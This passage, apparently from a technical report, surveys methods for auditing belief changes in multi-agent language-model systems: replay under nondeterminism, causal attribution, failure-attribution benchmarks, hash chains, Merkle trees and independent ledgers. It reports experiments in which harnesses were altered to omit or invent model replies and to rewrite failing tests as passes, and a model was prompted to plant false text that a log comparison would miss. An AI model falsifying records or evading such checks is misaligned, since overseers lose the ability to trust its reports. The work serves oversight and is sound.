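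Hardware and number format also matter. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) compared runs across GPU types, GPU counts and batch sizes, with the model always choosing the most probable token. Moving from two to four GPUs generally increased the variation in the top token's probability, while larger batches reduced it. Using 32-bit numbers instead of the 16-bit numbers in these tests largely eliminated the errors.

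Comparing only finished replies can hide such variation, so *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) compares token probabilities instead. The variation is especially relevant to a router that takes its scores from those probabilities, because a near-tie could flip on a rerun. A fixed entailment model also may not always return the same label for the same input. A contradiction score of 0.9001 might come back as 0.8999 and fall below a threshold of 0.90. A replay should therefore use the logged label and treat any rerun of the labelling model as a separate check.

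Exact repetition is possible with enough control over the system. *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) notes that a local model replays exactly if it handles one request at a time with a fixed seed. For shared servers, *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) describes two methods. One uses calculations that don't depend on batch size, but is somewhat slower. The other, LLM-42, checks the output as the model generates it and redoes parts where necessary, so most of the extra computation is for requests that need exact repetition. Customers of a hosted model usually can't choose either method.

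For hosted models, *Causal Agent Replay* reports how often the rerun agent takes the same action instead of claiming that the run is reproducible. An auditor can do the same. If 18 of 20 reruns end in "false", the audit report should give that rate. The two exceptions are not evidence that someone altered the log. The 18 matches also don't show that the logged reply is genuine, because a forger could have written a likely answer.

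An audit can succeed without an exact rerun. *LLM Non-Determinism in Deterministic Processes* (2026) argues that the record has to explain why the process adopted a result, which requires the inputs, external interactions, checks and resulting state, but not repeating the model's computation exactly. Alqithami's SciFact experiment followed this approach. He fixed the model version, temperature and seed, but warned that new runs on different hardware or software could still produce different outputs. He also stored the original outputs, so others can repeat his analysis without running the models.

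## Finding which inputs caused a change

A certificate records the trigger for a flip and the tokens that satisfied it, which shows that the flip was permitted. To find which inputs caused the flip, an auditor has to work out what would have happened if an input had been missing or different. This is straightforward for the router's updates, because anyone with the full log can replay them with an input removed. It is harder for a language model, because its answer may change by chance on a rerun, even with the same inputs.

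### Causes that the licence leaves out

Suppose an agent gives the library claim a 0.95 probability of being true, or odds of 19 to 1. Three contradicting tokens arrive in successive rounds, and under the contract each one divides the odds by four.

| Round | Token | Odds of "true" | Probability of "true" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | None | 19 | 0.95 |
| 1 | Council's budget page | 4.75 | 0.83 |
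| 2 | Council's accounts | 1.19 | 0.54 |
| 3 | Minutes of the budget vote | 0.30 | 0.23 |

The agent's top conclusion changes in round 3, and that round's certificate lists only the minutes. The minutes are enough to license the change, but they are only part of its cause. Without the budget page or the accounts, "true" would still lead at 0.54, so the change needed all three documents.

An auditor should also count rounds without evidence among the possible causes of a flip. Suppose three peers write only "false" before the first document arrives. The fallback, a 10% pull towards equal scores, lowers "true" from 0.95 to 0.905. Two tokens, the budget page and the accounts, then lower it to 0.37, and the conclusion flips. The round without evidence could not have licensed this flip, but "true" would still lead if that round had not happened. The fallback applies the same pull whatever the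 peers write. Each pull removes a tenth of the remaining distance to 0.5, so four such rounds would lower "true" to 0.795, and then a single token would cause a flip.

An input can cause an agent to change its conclusion without supporting the new one. For example, Wang and colleagues note that a false item in an agent's memory can cause an action while supporting nothing. They leave causal links out of their evidence graph, and mark only a "candidate" link where a source's content may have flowed into a claim without recorded support. An auditor therefore can't identify the causes of a change from an evidence graph alone and has to test for them.

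### Removing one input at a time

The simplest test is called leave-one-out. The auditor first fixes the outcome to explain, for example that "false" leads after the last round. The next steps are to delete one input, replay the updates, note whether the outcome changes, and restore the input before testing another. With $n$ inputs, this takes $n$ replays. *Cost-Utility Alignment in LLM Agent Trajectories* (2026), a survey, writes the effect of an event $e_i$ as

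$$\Delta U(e_i)=U(\tau)-U(\tau[e_i\to\varnothing])$$

where $\tau$ is the run and $U$ scores its outcome. The second term is the score after rerunning without the event. For a flip, $U$ can be 1 if "false" leads at the end and 0 otherwise. In the three-token case, $\Delta U$ is then 1 for every token.

The test fails when there is more evidence than necessary. Suppose a fourth contradicting token, a statement from the library service, arrives in round 4. Any three of the four are enough, so "false" still leads at the end if the auditor removes one. Every $\Delta U$ is therefore 0, although the four tokens together caused the change. If the outcome being tested is instead a flip in round 3, each of the first three tokens was necessary, because removing any one of them would delay the flip to round 4.

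The auditor also has to decide what replaces a deleted input. The result that three tokens are necessary assumes that deleting a token also removes its whole round. If the round remains, it becomes social-only and the fallback applies. Deleting the budget page then leaves "true" at 0.37, and deleting the accounts leaves it at 0.49, so the flip still happens in both cases. Only deleting the minutes prevents it, so only one token is necessary. Keeping the round is more realistic if the peers would have sent their messages anyway. This choice is easy to overlook, and the audit report should state which version it used.

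### Testing sets and sharing the credit

When evidence is redundant, an auditor can test groups of inputs. A sufficient set produces the flip even with all other inputs removed. A necessary set here means a group whose removal prevents the flip. With four tokens, the smallest sufficient sets have three members and the smallest necessary sets have two.

A quick way to find a sufficient set is to go through the inputs once, permanently removing each one if the flip still happens without it. After $n$ replays, the remaining inputs are sufficient, and none of them can be removed as long as extra evidence never reverses a flip. The result depends on the order of removal and may not be the smallest sufficient set. To find the smallest, the auditor has to try all single inputs, then all pairs, and so on. There may also be many equally good answers. If any three of 20 interchangeable tokens are sufficient,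 the auditor has no reason to choose one of the 1,140 possible groups over another.

Shapley values, a method from game theory, divide the credit instead. Let $v(S)$ be 1 if the inputs in set $S$ produce the flip and 0 if they don't. The share of input $i$, out of the full set $N$ of $n$ inputs, is

$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\bigr]$$

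This is an average over every possible order of adding the inputs to an empty list. An input gets the credit in an order if adding it produces the flip. With four interchangeable tokens, the third one added always produces the flip. Each token is third in a quarter of the orders, so each gets a quarter of the credit. These orders are only for counting, and each replay keeps the tokens' original timing.

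The table compares the methods, assuming that a deleted token's round disappears too.

| Inputs | Removing one | Smallest sufficient sets | Smallest necessary sets | Shapley shares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three tokens | Always prevents the flip | All three | Any one | One third each |
| Four tokens | Never prevents the flip | Any three | Any two | One quarter each |
| Social-only round, then two tokens | Always prevents the flip | All three inputs | Any one | One third each |

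In the last row, the social-only round gets as much credit as each document. This correctly describes what caused the change, but a report should never present Shapley shares as degrees of support, because that would badly mislead readers about the evidence.

Exact Shapley values take a lot of computation because they require testing every subset of the tokens, and twenty tokens have 1,048,576 subsets. Replaying a router on all of them would take about 17 minutes at a thousandth of a second each, but rerunning a language model would take about two months at five seconds each. *Unlocking the Power of Multi-Agent LLM for Reasoning* (2025), which uses influence scores to train agents, calls the direct calculation infeasible. It instead measures how much a step influences the next one and averages this over similar steps from other runs.

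An auditor can also estimate the shares by sampling orders. For 20 tokens, 1,000 random orders take at most 20,000 replays and estimate each share with a standard error of at most 1.6 percentage points, again assuming that extra evidence never reverses a flip. Even with sampling, some subsets could never have occurred, such as the accounts without the budget page if the agent found the accounts only through a link on that page. The shares also depend on how the system divides the log, because a document stored as two tokens can receive two shares.

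### Rerunning the language model

A fixed update rule gives the same result every time, so each question needs only one replay. A language model can give different answers to the same prompt, so the auditor has to rerun it and compare how often each answer appears. Suppose 18 of 20 reruns end in "false" with the budget page in the prompt, and 12 of 20 without it. The difference is 30 percentage points, but its 95% confidence interval runs from about 5 to 55. With 200 reruns of each prompt and the same proportions, the interval narrows to about 22 to 38.

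Even an exact difference doesn't show whether the flip in the logged run depended on the page. If 90 of 100 runs end in "false" with the page and 60 without it, at least 30 of those 90 depended on the page. At most 40 did, because only 40 runs would have ended in "true" without it. If the logged run was typical of those 90, the chance that it needed the page is between 33% and 44%. Auditors can report that the page made the flip more likely, but not that the flip wouldn't have happened without it.

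Deleting a passage also changes the length and wording of the prompt, which alone may affect the answer. *Semantic Cooperative Games for Contribution Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) controls for this by replaying the same agent with the original context, with a rewritten context that keeps the supporting content, and with that content removed. Rewriting barely changed the average probability of the statement under test, from 0.958 to 0.960, while removing the content lowered it to 0.021. This control takes little extra computation and is worth copying, although removal would probably make a smaller difference for an agent choosing between two answers it already finds plausible.

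When removing an early input, an auditor must decide whether to keep later events as the system logged them. Suppose the peers' "false" messages led an agent to search for the budget page. If the auditor removes the messages but keeps the search result, the router still records the flip, so the messages seem irrelevant. If the agent has to act again without the messages, it may never search. The first test measures only the messages' direct effect on the update, while the second also includes their effect through the search. An auditor who suspects peer pressure needs both tests.

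*Causal Agent Replay* resamples one step from the same model, reruns the later steps and measures how the distribution of outcomes shifts. It also estimates Shapley values for steps that interact. Its validation used synthetic cases with known causes, so its accuracy on real disputes is less certain.

### Injecting altered evidence

Altering an input can reveal more than deleting it. In the library case, the auditor could change the budget page's figure for this year from 4.4 to 3.0 million, which would make the claimed 40% cut correct. If the agent still answers "false" about as often, the figure did not cause its answer. The alteration has to be consistent with the other documents, or the agent may react to the contradiction. The test should run on a separate copy to keep invented passages out of the live log.

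Moore and colleagues built Ask WhAI for experiments of this kind. In their simulator, agents running on GPT-4o play medical specialists who see a fictional child with sudden, severe obsessive-compulsive symptoms after an infection. Doctors have long disagreed about whether infections cause such symptoms. The agents write to a shared medical record, and a laboratory agent releases hidden test results only if a doctor orders the test. At breakpoints between appointments, the researchers can ask an agent for its belief and its reasons without adding the exchange to the record. They can also change what it has read, hide notes, insert test results or reorder appointments. The system stores each reply with the prompt and settings that produced it, so unchanged parts replay identically.

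In one experiment, Moore and colleagues gave every agent a bulletin stating that the American Academy of Pediatrics had recognised the syndrome as a research focus. Without the bulletin, the pediatrician agent was sceptical of an infectious cause after appointments 1 and 3 and neutral after appointment 15. With it, the agent was sceptical after appointment 1, neutral after appointment 3 and believed in an infectious cause after appointment 15. All the agents except the neurologist shifted. Most other attempts to change the agents' assumptions had little effect until the researchers inserted an invented article from the Academy asserting that infections can trigger such symptoms. Moore and colleagues suggest that the agents respond to a source's apparent authority as well as its content. An auditor could test this by changing only the stated source of a text.

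Another experiment tried six orders of specialists over 16 appointments, with three runs of each. The pediatrician's belief rose over successive appointments. Rheumatologists had the most influence when they came early, and neurologists had the least. But changing the order can also change the evidence, because a later specialist may see a test result only because an earlier one requested the test. The experiment therefore doesn't isolate the effect of hearing one opinion before another. Three runs per order is also a small sample, and the whole study uses a single synthetic case.

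The wording of the question at a breakpoint also affected the agent's answer. When the researchers asked for ten possible diagnoses before asking for the main one, infection-related explanations appeared earlier. Changing the wording between two breakpoints could therefore also cause the agent's answer to change.

### Blaming an agent or a step for a failure

A larger body of research tries to identify the agent and step responsible for a failed run. *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training* (2026) defines the usual target as the earliest critical error that caused the failure. An auditor explaining a flip, by contrast, already knows from the log which agent flipped and when, and is looking for the inputs that caused it. The flip may also be correct and have no error among its causes, as when an accurate budget page corrects a false belief.

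Who&When, the standard benchmark, contains 184 failed runs, each labelled with a responsible agent and a decisive step. *When Only the Final Text Survives* (Nian, Cao and colleagues, 2026) compared three ways for a language model to read the logs of these runs. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) also reports figures for direct screening by a language model. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

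| Runs and method | Correct agent | Correct step |
|---|---|---|
| Who&When, whole log at once | 54.3 | 12.5 |
| Who&When, one step after another | 35.2 | 25.5 |
| Who&When, binary search | 44.1 | 24.0 |
| Who&When, hand-crafted systems, direct screening | 53.5 | 19.0 |
| Who&When, automatically generated systems, direct screening | 42.1 | 29.4 |

Identifying the responsible step is much harder than identifying the responsible agent. *Error-Propagation Modeling* proposes a method that models how errors spread from step to step. It improved step accuracy on both kinds of system, but step accuracy remained below agent accuracy. An auditor should therefore treat a model's interpretation of a log as a hypothesis to test.

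Reading only the last message would often point to the wrong agent. *CoLFA* (2026) examined failures whose decisive error was an agent's decision. The error came from an agent other than the one that wrote the final output in 65.3% of such cases in one collection of long runs, and in 36.8% in the hand-crafted part of Who&When. Better logs also help. *TelemetrySuffBench* (2026) cites another benchmark that measured gains of up to 76.5% when a method received complete traces, including the agents' inputs, instead of outputs alone.

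Human labels can be wrong, so some newer benchmarks create failures with a known cause. *ReCast* (2026) describes how the builders of Who&When Pro injected errors into successful runs and kept only the 12,326 that then failed. This makes the cause much clearer, but the injection can leave traces that reveal the answer. Xu and Gao (2026), in *Auditing Failure Attribution*, found such traces in 311 runs of a text-game agent. A simple word-based classifier identified the faulty step every time, even though it looked at each step separately and could not check one against another. In 310 of these runs, the agent's written reasoning also stopped at the error, because the steps after the injection contained none.

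Models trained on these labels scored at least 99.7%, but their scores fell by 31 to 99 percentage points when Xu and Gao added ordinary reasoning after the error. GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 5 and o3, which had no such training, identified the faulty step in 56–59% of runs. Xu and Gao tested only GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 5 with the added reasoning, and the two models' scores fell by at most 9 points. A high benchmark score therefore doesn't show that a model can find causes in a real log.

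Scoring can also mislead. In a benchmark that asks for all the faulty agents, blaming every agent scored 49.2% on a measure that gives partial credit, while GPT-4.1 scored 50.0%. When Xu and Gao required exactly the right set, blaming every agent scored 1.5% and GPT-4.1 scored 20.7%. Tests of tools that explain flips should also penalise wrongly named causes, because otherwise a tool that lists every message will look useful.

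Omissions are especially hard to locate. *VERSE* (2026) tested a model on 1,354 runs with one injected fault each. The model's first guess at the type of fault was right in 62.0% of runs, but it named the exact step in only 36.9%. When the fault was the deletion of a decisive edit, that figure fell to 4.4%. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) replayed failed customer-service tasks to find the first action after which success was impossible. Most of the failures had no such action, because the agent had left something undone. An auditor faces the same difficulty with a social-only round that weakens a belief, or a search that nobody ran.

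*Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) attributes the low scores to benchmarks that accept only one answer per failure, when several may be plausible. That may not explain the whole problem, since models also miss faults that researchers injected deliberately. But the four-token example supports the objection to single answers, because no single token in it can be called the cause.

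### Recovering authorship when the logs are lost

Sometimes only the final text survives, for example after someone copies it into an email. Nian and colleagues propose a method that hides each agent's identity in its choice of words. Every agent has a secret key that slightly changes the probabilities of the tokens it generates. An auditor who holds the keys scores short stretches of text against each key, finds where the best-matching key changes, and assigns each segment to an agent.

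With four to six agents, the method assigned between 82% and 87% of the text's tokens to the right agent. Language models using the text alone scored below 33%. The hidden signal did not significantly reduce accuracy on two reasoning benchmarks. When the researchers removed the agents' names from Who&When logs, standard methods identified the responsible agent in at most 4.2% of cases. Using the recovered names raised this to 21.5–24.5%, compared with 33–54% on complete logs with the same signal.

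The agents have to use their keys from the start, so the method doesn't work on text that was already produced without them. Heavy rewriting weakens the signal, and Nian and colleagues don't address deliberate forgery. Authorship is also only a small part of explaining a flip. If the final text includes "the ministry has denied it", the auditor may learn which agent wrote this, but not which agents read it or whether it changed any of their answers. The order of segments doesn't show which agents exchanged messages either.

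### What an agent's own reasons are worth

Asking the agent why it changed its answer is the easiest method, but the reply is another model output and may not describe what caused the change.

Batra and colleagues provide some of the most direct evidence. Many agents that switched answers after debate already favoured the new answer before they wrote any reasoning. The researchers also compared these agents with ones that had only reflected on their own answers. Among questions where both groups produced switches, the new answer was detectable at the start more often after debate than after reflection on 87% of questions for Qwen, 86% for Gemma and 64% for Llama. When the new answer was detectable at the start after debate, the peers' messages had probably moved the agent before it wrote any reasoning. The reasoning could still have kept the agent from switching back, and it may have contributed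 more when the new answer emerged only later.

Models also misjudge the basis of their own answers. In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) had three models look for faults in records of coding agents and quote the passages behind their conclusions. The models then labelled each passage according to whether it rested on anything besides the coding agent's own words, and the researchers checked the labels with fixed rules. The models named the fault correctly in 74–91% of runs, but overstated the share of passages with independent support by 18, 46 and 55 percentage points. Between 4% and 15% of their quotations didn't appear in the records. The experiment tested whether the models could identify where their evidence came from, not what had caused their answers. But causes are harder to identify, and a model that gets the origin of a quoted passage wrong is unlikely to report them reliably.

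In a similar case from the Ask WhAI study, the neurologist agent kept citing a 2008 study as a refutation of the infection hypothesis, although Moore and colleagues say it doesn't support that claim. An agent can also leave out a cause. In the *Silent Dissent* experiment, hiding one model's earlier answer from it made it far more likely to give in to its peers, and an agent would be unlikely to mention a line missing from its prompt.

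An agent's stated reason is still useful as a hypothesis. If the agent has read 20 documents, the reason suggests which one to test first. If the agent writes that the minutes convinced it, the auditor can rerun the step many times with and without the minutes and compare the share of "false" answers. The auditor can also keep the minutes but reverse the claims in them. If neither change has much effect, the log should keep the reason as the agent's own statement, and the auditor should test other inputs.

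## Checking a finished audit trail

Replaying a log or searching it for causes is reliable only if the log is sound, so the auditor has to check that nobody changed it, that nothing is missing and that the router followed the contract. A program can do much of this from the log alone, but finding missing entries usually requires a record that someone else kept.

### Six checks on a short log

The invented log below covers one agent in the library case and contains one planted fault. The agent's contract applies the same updates as before. A validated token that contradicts "true" divides the odds of "true" by four (trigger 1), and one that supports "true" multiplies them by four (trigger 2). Trigger 1 has priority, and the fallback is a 10% pull towards equality.

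| Round | Validated tokens received | Certificate | "True" before | "True" after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | Fallback | 0.600 | 0.590 |
| 2 | t03: budget page, contradicts "true" | Trigger 1, {t03} | 0.590 | 0.265 |
| 3 | None | Fallback | 0.265 | 0.288 |
| 4 | t12: council's accounts, contradict "true"; t15: newspaper article, supports "true" | Trigger 2, {t15} | 0.288 | 0.618 |

The auditor first checks that nobody has altered the log. In a sealed log, each record contains a hash of the previous record, and a program can recompute these hashes. If someone later changed the 0.265 in round 2, the recomputed hash would no longer match the one stored in round 3. After a mismatch, the auditor should stop until they find an intact copy, because the remaining checks would otherwise test altered records.

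The auditor next counts the records. Each agent needs exactly one per round, including rounds that ended in fallback. If round 2 had two records, one with an accepted update and one with a fallback, the auditor couldn't tell which scores the system used. If round 3 were missing, the scores would jump from 0.265 at the end of round 2 to 0.288 at the start of round 4. If the missing round was a fallback that left the scores unchanged, there would be no jump, so the records also need round numbers. The auditor can't detect a missing last round from these numbers alone, and so has to get the total number of rounds from another source.

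The auditor then has to rerun the tokens' original checks, using the clock time, keys and validator versions in force when the checks first ran. A check might fail because a budget page was nine days old when the contract allowed seven, or because the page belonged to another case. If a signing key has been withdrawn, its old signatures still count if the operator was replacing it routinely, but if someone stole the key, the auditor has to find out when.

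Round 4 fails the next check, which is whether the named trigger held and had priority. Trigger 2 held because the newspaper article supports "true", and the article is a proper witness for it. But the council's accounts arrived in the same round and contradict "true", so trigger 1 also held, and the router should have applied it because it takes priority. The score would then have fallen to 0.092 instead of rising to 0.618. The certificate lists only the article, so the auditor can find this fault only by checking everything that arrived in the round.

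A fallback in a round where a trigger held may be legitimate. Alqithami lets a router reject an update as long as it logs the reason, such as having reached its limit on checking. He proves that such rejections can't produce an unlicensed flip, though they can delay a correction.

The auditor also recomputes each update. Round 4 passes because multiplying the odds by four turns 0.288 into 0.618. A logged score of 0.200 after round 2 would fail. This check matters most when agents compute their own scores and the router only accepts or rejects them, since an agent could then attach a valid certificate to any number. The log should hold unrounded scores, because rounding can cause small mismatches. An auditor who starts from the rounded 0.265 gets 0.2885 for round 3, but the exact value is 0.2881.

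Finally, every flip needs an accepted certificate. Rounds 2 and 4 both have one, so the log passes. A fallback round that changed the top conclusion from {true} to {true, false} would fail, because a new tie also counts as a flip.

Only one of the six checks therefore detects the planted fault. An auditor who looked only for flips without certificates would have approved a log in which the router's mistake reversed the verdict.

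Alqithami's procedure has the same checks but counts the records later. Counting them early keeps the auditor from replaying past a gap in the records. He recommends reporting the earliest round that fails and the check it failed. This is sensible because later failures may only be consequences of the first. A clean result covers only the recorded rounds and doesn't guarantee that the router will follow the rules next time.

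### Detecting changes to the log

How much the check for alterations proves depends on how the system sealed the log. In a hash chain, the hash of each record covers its content and the previous hash:

$$h_i=H(\mathrm{record}_i \,\|\, h_{i-1})$$

Here $H$ is the hash function and $\|$ joins two pieces of data. A change to record 2 changes $h_2$ and every hash after it. But someone who controls the whole log can recompute those hashes, so the auditor can rely on the chain only if they have a trustworthy copy of the latest hash.

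A Merkle tree hashes records in pairs, then hashes the results in pairs, until a single hash, the root, remains. With four records, the operator can prove that record 2 belongs to the log by supplying that record, the hash of record 1 and the combined hash of records 3 and 4. The auditor checks the proof by recomputing the root. For 100 records, the proof needs seven hashes. The operator doesn't have to disclose the other records, which may be confidential.

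A digital signature on the root proves that the holder of a particular key approved it, but that person can still sign a different version of the log for another auditor. Outside anchoring, in which the operator deposits the root with a timestamping service, a public transparency log or a blockchain, makes this harder. The deposit proves that a log with this root existed by a certain time, but it can't restore the records if the operator loses them.

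In *Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026), each record covers an agent's proposed action, the policy checks and human approval it received, what actually ran and what changed. It also names the sources and code versions involved, and any other agent that requested the action. The system groups every 100 records into a Merkle tree and hashes each tree's root together with the previous one, so a missing batch leaves a visible break. It publishes only the resulting hash on a blockchain.

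They tested it on a synthetic log of 10,000 events, trying each attack at ten positions, including the last two. The table gives the percentage of attacks detected after they added each layer.

| Attack | Hash chain | Plus Merkle tree | Plus outside anchor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edit a record | 90 | 100 | 100 |
| Delete a record | 90 | 100 | 100 |
| Reorder records | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Present a second version of the log | 0 | 0 | 100 |

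There were no false alarms. The chain missed changes to the last record because no later record contained its hash. The tree caught them because the verifier had the hashes from when the system closed the batch. But the 10,000 events filled exactly 100 batches, so every record was in a closed batch. In a live system, the newest records may not be in one yet. Each percentage is based on only ten positions. The results largely follow from the design, so they show that the program works but are weak evidence of how it would perform against real attackers.

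An attacker who takes over the machine can write false records from then on, because sealing protects only records sealed before the takeover. More frequent anchoring shortens the period in which the attacker can rewrite recent records. Bindschaedler and colleagues consider a blockchain worthwhile mainly when parties in a dispute have not agreed on an intermediary. Within one organisation, they think it is enough to keep a hash chain on storage that prevents overwriting.

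### What the log never contained

None of these methods shows that the system recorded everything. Suppose the minutes of the budget vote reached the agent in round 3, but the router left them out of the log. The log would show a fallback, correct arithmetic and an event without tokens, and it would pass all six checks for that round. Bindschaedler and colleagues explicitly exclude completeness from their goals. If an action bypasses their recorder, or someone suppresses it before it enters a batch, the log alone can't reveal the gap.

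Dai and colleagues tested this with coding agents. The software that runs such an agent, called a harness, passes messages to the model, calls tools on its behalf and writes the record. The researchers added a hash chain to one harness, Aider, and then made it write false records. In 14 runs Aider left out the model's reply, and in another 14 it added a sentence the model had not produced. The hash chain passed verification in all 28 runs.

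Records can also lose content without any interference. SWE-agent, a widely used harness, accepts one tool call per reply. If the model sends more than one, the harness rejects the reply and prompts the model for a single call, without saving the reply or the rejection. It dropped replies for this or one other reason in 19 of 28 runs with GPT-5.5. Across all five harnesses tested, 33 of 365 unaltered records would have misled a reader, nearly all of them from SWE-agent.

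Dai and colleagues also had a language model read the source code of 16 agent frameworks. It found none with a record that an outsider could check without trusting the software that wrote it. A model from another company agreed on 15 of the 16 and gave the other one partial credit. No human checked this finding.

Careful reading doesn't solve the problem. The researchers made one change to each of 115 records, removing, rewriting or inventing something. Readers saw either the altered record or the original, never both together. The table gives the percentage of records they called altered.

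| Reader | Altered records | Original records |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 49 | 5 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 49 | 20 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 85 | 42 |
| Three people, majority verdict | 37 | 10 |

Gemini found the most alterations but also wrongly flagged two in five originals. Omissions were even harder to detect, and neither DeepSeek nor Claude could do so reliably. When the researchers asked directly whether Aider's records were faithful, DeepSeek objected to 8 of the 14 records with a missing reply and 11 of the 14 faithful ones. Claude objected to 7 of 14 and 5 of 13, respectively.

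### Comparing two independent records

Dai and colleagues therefore had separate software keep a second record, or ledger. A harness has to exchange messages with the model and act on the computer, whatever it writes in its own log. The ledger records those messages, the programs that start and the files that change. A program then compares the ledger with the harness's log. An entry found only in the ledger was omitted from the log, and an entry found only in the log was added or changed.

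The strictest test fixed the comparison rules before 84 runs across three harnesses with GPT-5.5. The comparison found 64 of 66 alterations and reported no false additions or changes in the 84 clean records. Even if those records were independent, the false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 3.5%. The comparison also correctly reported missing content in 15 clean records, where SWE-agent had dropped tool calls.

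An earlier test found 109 of 115 alterations in five record formats. The rules set in advance flagged 37 of the 115 clean records. The researchers reduced this to one by adding exemptions after reading the records, so the final false-alarm rate is less informative than the detection rate.

They also gave a language model the rules and the ledger and asked it to add something false that the comparison would miss. All 65 attempts with newly written text failed, but all 35 that repeated a genuine sentence succeeded because the rules required only that each sentence appear in the ledger. A stricter version, which lets each ledger entry match only one sentence, caught all 50 attempts in the second round but also flagged 2 of 21 clean records from one harness.

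A harness can also give the model false information, which the ledger of messages then records. In 14 runs, the researchers had software rewrite failed test results as passes before they reached the model or the record. The ledger of programs exposed all 11 runs that had a failed result to rewrite, because it held the test program's failing exit code. The last tool output of a run never goes back to the model, so the ledger holds only its exit code. An operator could also rewrite the ledger. To check for this, the researchers compared it with the model provider's own copies of 708 calls, and all of them matched.

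Alqithami's router has the same weakness as a harness, because it writes the only log of its decisions. He notes that his reference version doesn't make the log tamper-evident. In the news-checking system, the search server could keep its own list of the passages it returned and the cases they were for. The missing minutes would then appear in that list but not in the router's log. Messages between agents would also need an independent record. The experiments didn't test this use. They covered coding tasks of at most seven minutes, with one operator and no groups of agents persuading each other.

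### Tracing the first wrong conclusion

An agent can still reach a wrong conclusion when the log is complete. To narrow the search for the cause, Alqithami classifies the faults that can occur when an agent first changes from a right answer to a wrong one. He assumes that every trigger requires evidence, that the fallback preserves the top conclusion and that the router rejects certificates without tokens. At least one of these five faults must then have occurred.

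| Fault | Example | What settles it |
|---|---|---|
| The router executed the update wrongly | It multiplied the odds by eight instead of four | Recomputing the update |
| The certificate was faulty | The router used a trigger without priority | The full event in the log |
| A token was stale or belonged to another case | An agent cited last year's budget page | The token's date and case number |
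| A token was false | A newspaper printed the wrong figure | A source outside the log |
| The rule was bad | The contract lowered "true" because an accurate page didn't mention the cut | Examining the rule, once the facts are known |

The proof works by elimination. If the router executed every update correctly, a fallback can't have removed the right answer from the top, so the step that removed it must have used a trigger. If the certificate was also in order, and its tokens were fresh, relevant and true, the error must be in the rule.

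Several faults can occur together, as in round 4 of the library log. Suppose the council did cut the budget by 12%, so "false" is correct. The agent reached that answer in round 2 and lost it in round 4. The theorem assumes a run that starts with the right answer, so the analysis has to begin after round 2. The certificate was faulty because trigger 1 had priority, and the newspaper article was also false. Correcting either fault alone would have preserved the right answer. If the router had applied the priority, "true" would have fallen to 0.092. If the article had reported 12%, it would not have supported "true", and only trigger 1 would have held. The classification identifies both faults but not which one is to blame. Withheld evidence may also have mattered, although it isn't one of the five faults.

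The auditor also can't complete the classification from the log alone, because someone has to know the right answer to tell which step was the first wrong one. For round 4, someone has to establish what the council actually spent.

If the rule was bad, the auditor also needs to know who approved it, but a belief log may record only the version of the contract. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) proposes a wider trail that links technical changes to the decisions behind them. Small programs collect events from an organisation's existing tools, a store accepts new entries but no changes to old ones, and an interface lets auditors search and verify the entries. Each approval, and each waiver that allows an exception, has its own record with the reasons and scope.

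In a scenario invented by Ojewale and colleagues, a bank's chatbot recommends an unsuitable mortgage. Investigators need the model version, prompt templates, settings and approvals, but these are scattered across tracking tools, configuration files and emails. In the library case, an audit trail that brought such records together could show who approved the two triggers and whether anyone changed the threshold for "contradicts" before round 4. It would also give an auditor the versions needed to revalidate old tokens. Ojewale and colleagues provide a Python library to show that their design is feasible, but their scenarios only illustrate how it could help an investigation.

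### Testing the checks with planted faults

Testing an auditing program only on clean logs doesn't reveal whether it detects faults, because a program that approves every log would also pass. To test detection, the auditor can make several copies of a clean log and plant one fault in each, with a separate fault for each check the program performs. The auditor then counts the faults the program misses and the false alarms it raises on unaltered copies.

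Alqithami ran a small test of this kind on the gate that admits evidence in his SciFact experiment. He took 108 tokens labelled as supporting or contradicting a claim and made faulty versions with the wrong context, an expired date or altered content. The full gate rejected every faulty version and accepted every intact token. When he removed the check for a given fault, the gate accepted every token with that fault, so no other check was catching it.

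The result provides little evidence about deliberate attacks. Each token carried an ordinary hash of its content, which anyone can compute without a secret key. An attacker who replaces the passage can therefore replace the hash too, and the token will pass. A signature would prevent this as long as the attacker doesn't have the key. The gate also used a fixed artificial clock, so the test doesn't show that a live system would reject old evidence on time.

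Planted faults have to be consistent with the rest of the log. If a tester changes the trigger in round 4 but leaves the old hashes in place, the check for alterations will catch the change and the priority check will go untested. The tester should therefore recompute the hashes and any scores that depend on the fault. Dai and colleagues went further and used their alterations only after a strong language model, shown both versions side by side, could identify the altered one no more often than chance. This took five repairs to their alteration program.

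The test should introduce some faults before the system seals the log, such as a search result that the router never records. The six checks will miss these faults, so the test has to include the second record. Someone who did not write the checks should choose the faults, and the rules should be final before the test begins.

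## What evidence requirements do to accuracy

A system whose log passes every check can still give worse answers than a system with no evidence requirement. The requirement keeps an agent from giving up an answer just because its peers disagree, whether the answer is right or wrong. Most measurements of this trade-off come from Alqithami, who tested a gate in simulations and on two benchmarks. The gate is a router that keeps an agent's top conclusion unless validated evidence satisfies a trigger. Some of his results follow directly from how he set up the experiments.

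### Discussion without evidence

In his first simulation, 20 agents choose between a true and a false answer over ten rounds, and no evidence arrives. Each agent starts with random probabilities and is equally likely to start out right or wrong. In the baseline, an agent mixes its probabilities with the average in its neighbourhood, then sharpens the result by squaring each probability and rescaling them to sum to one. Under the gate, the only update is the fallback, a 10% pull towards equal scores. The table gives the share of 500 trials per network in which all 20 agents ended on the false answer with a confidence of at least 0.9.

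| Network | Baseline | Gate | Mean final confidence, baseline | Mean final confidence, gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ring | 0.2% | 0% | 0.99 | 0.54 |
| Random, 30% of possible links | 25.6% | 0% | 0.98 | 0.54 |
| Fully connected | 48.8% | 0% | 0.995 | 0.54 |

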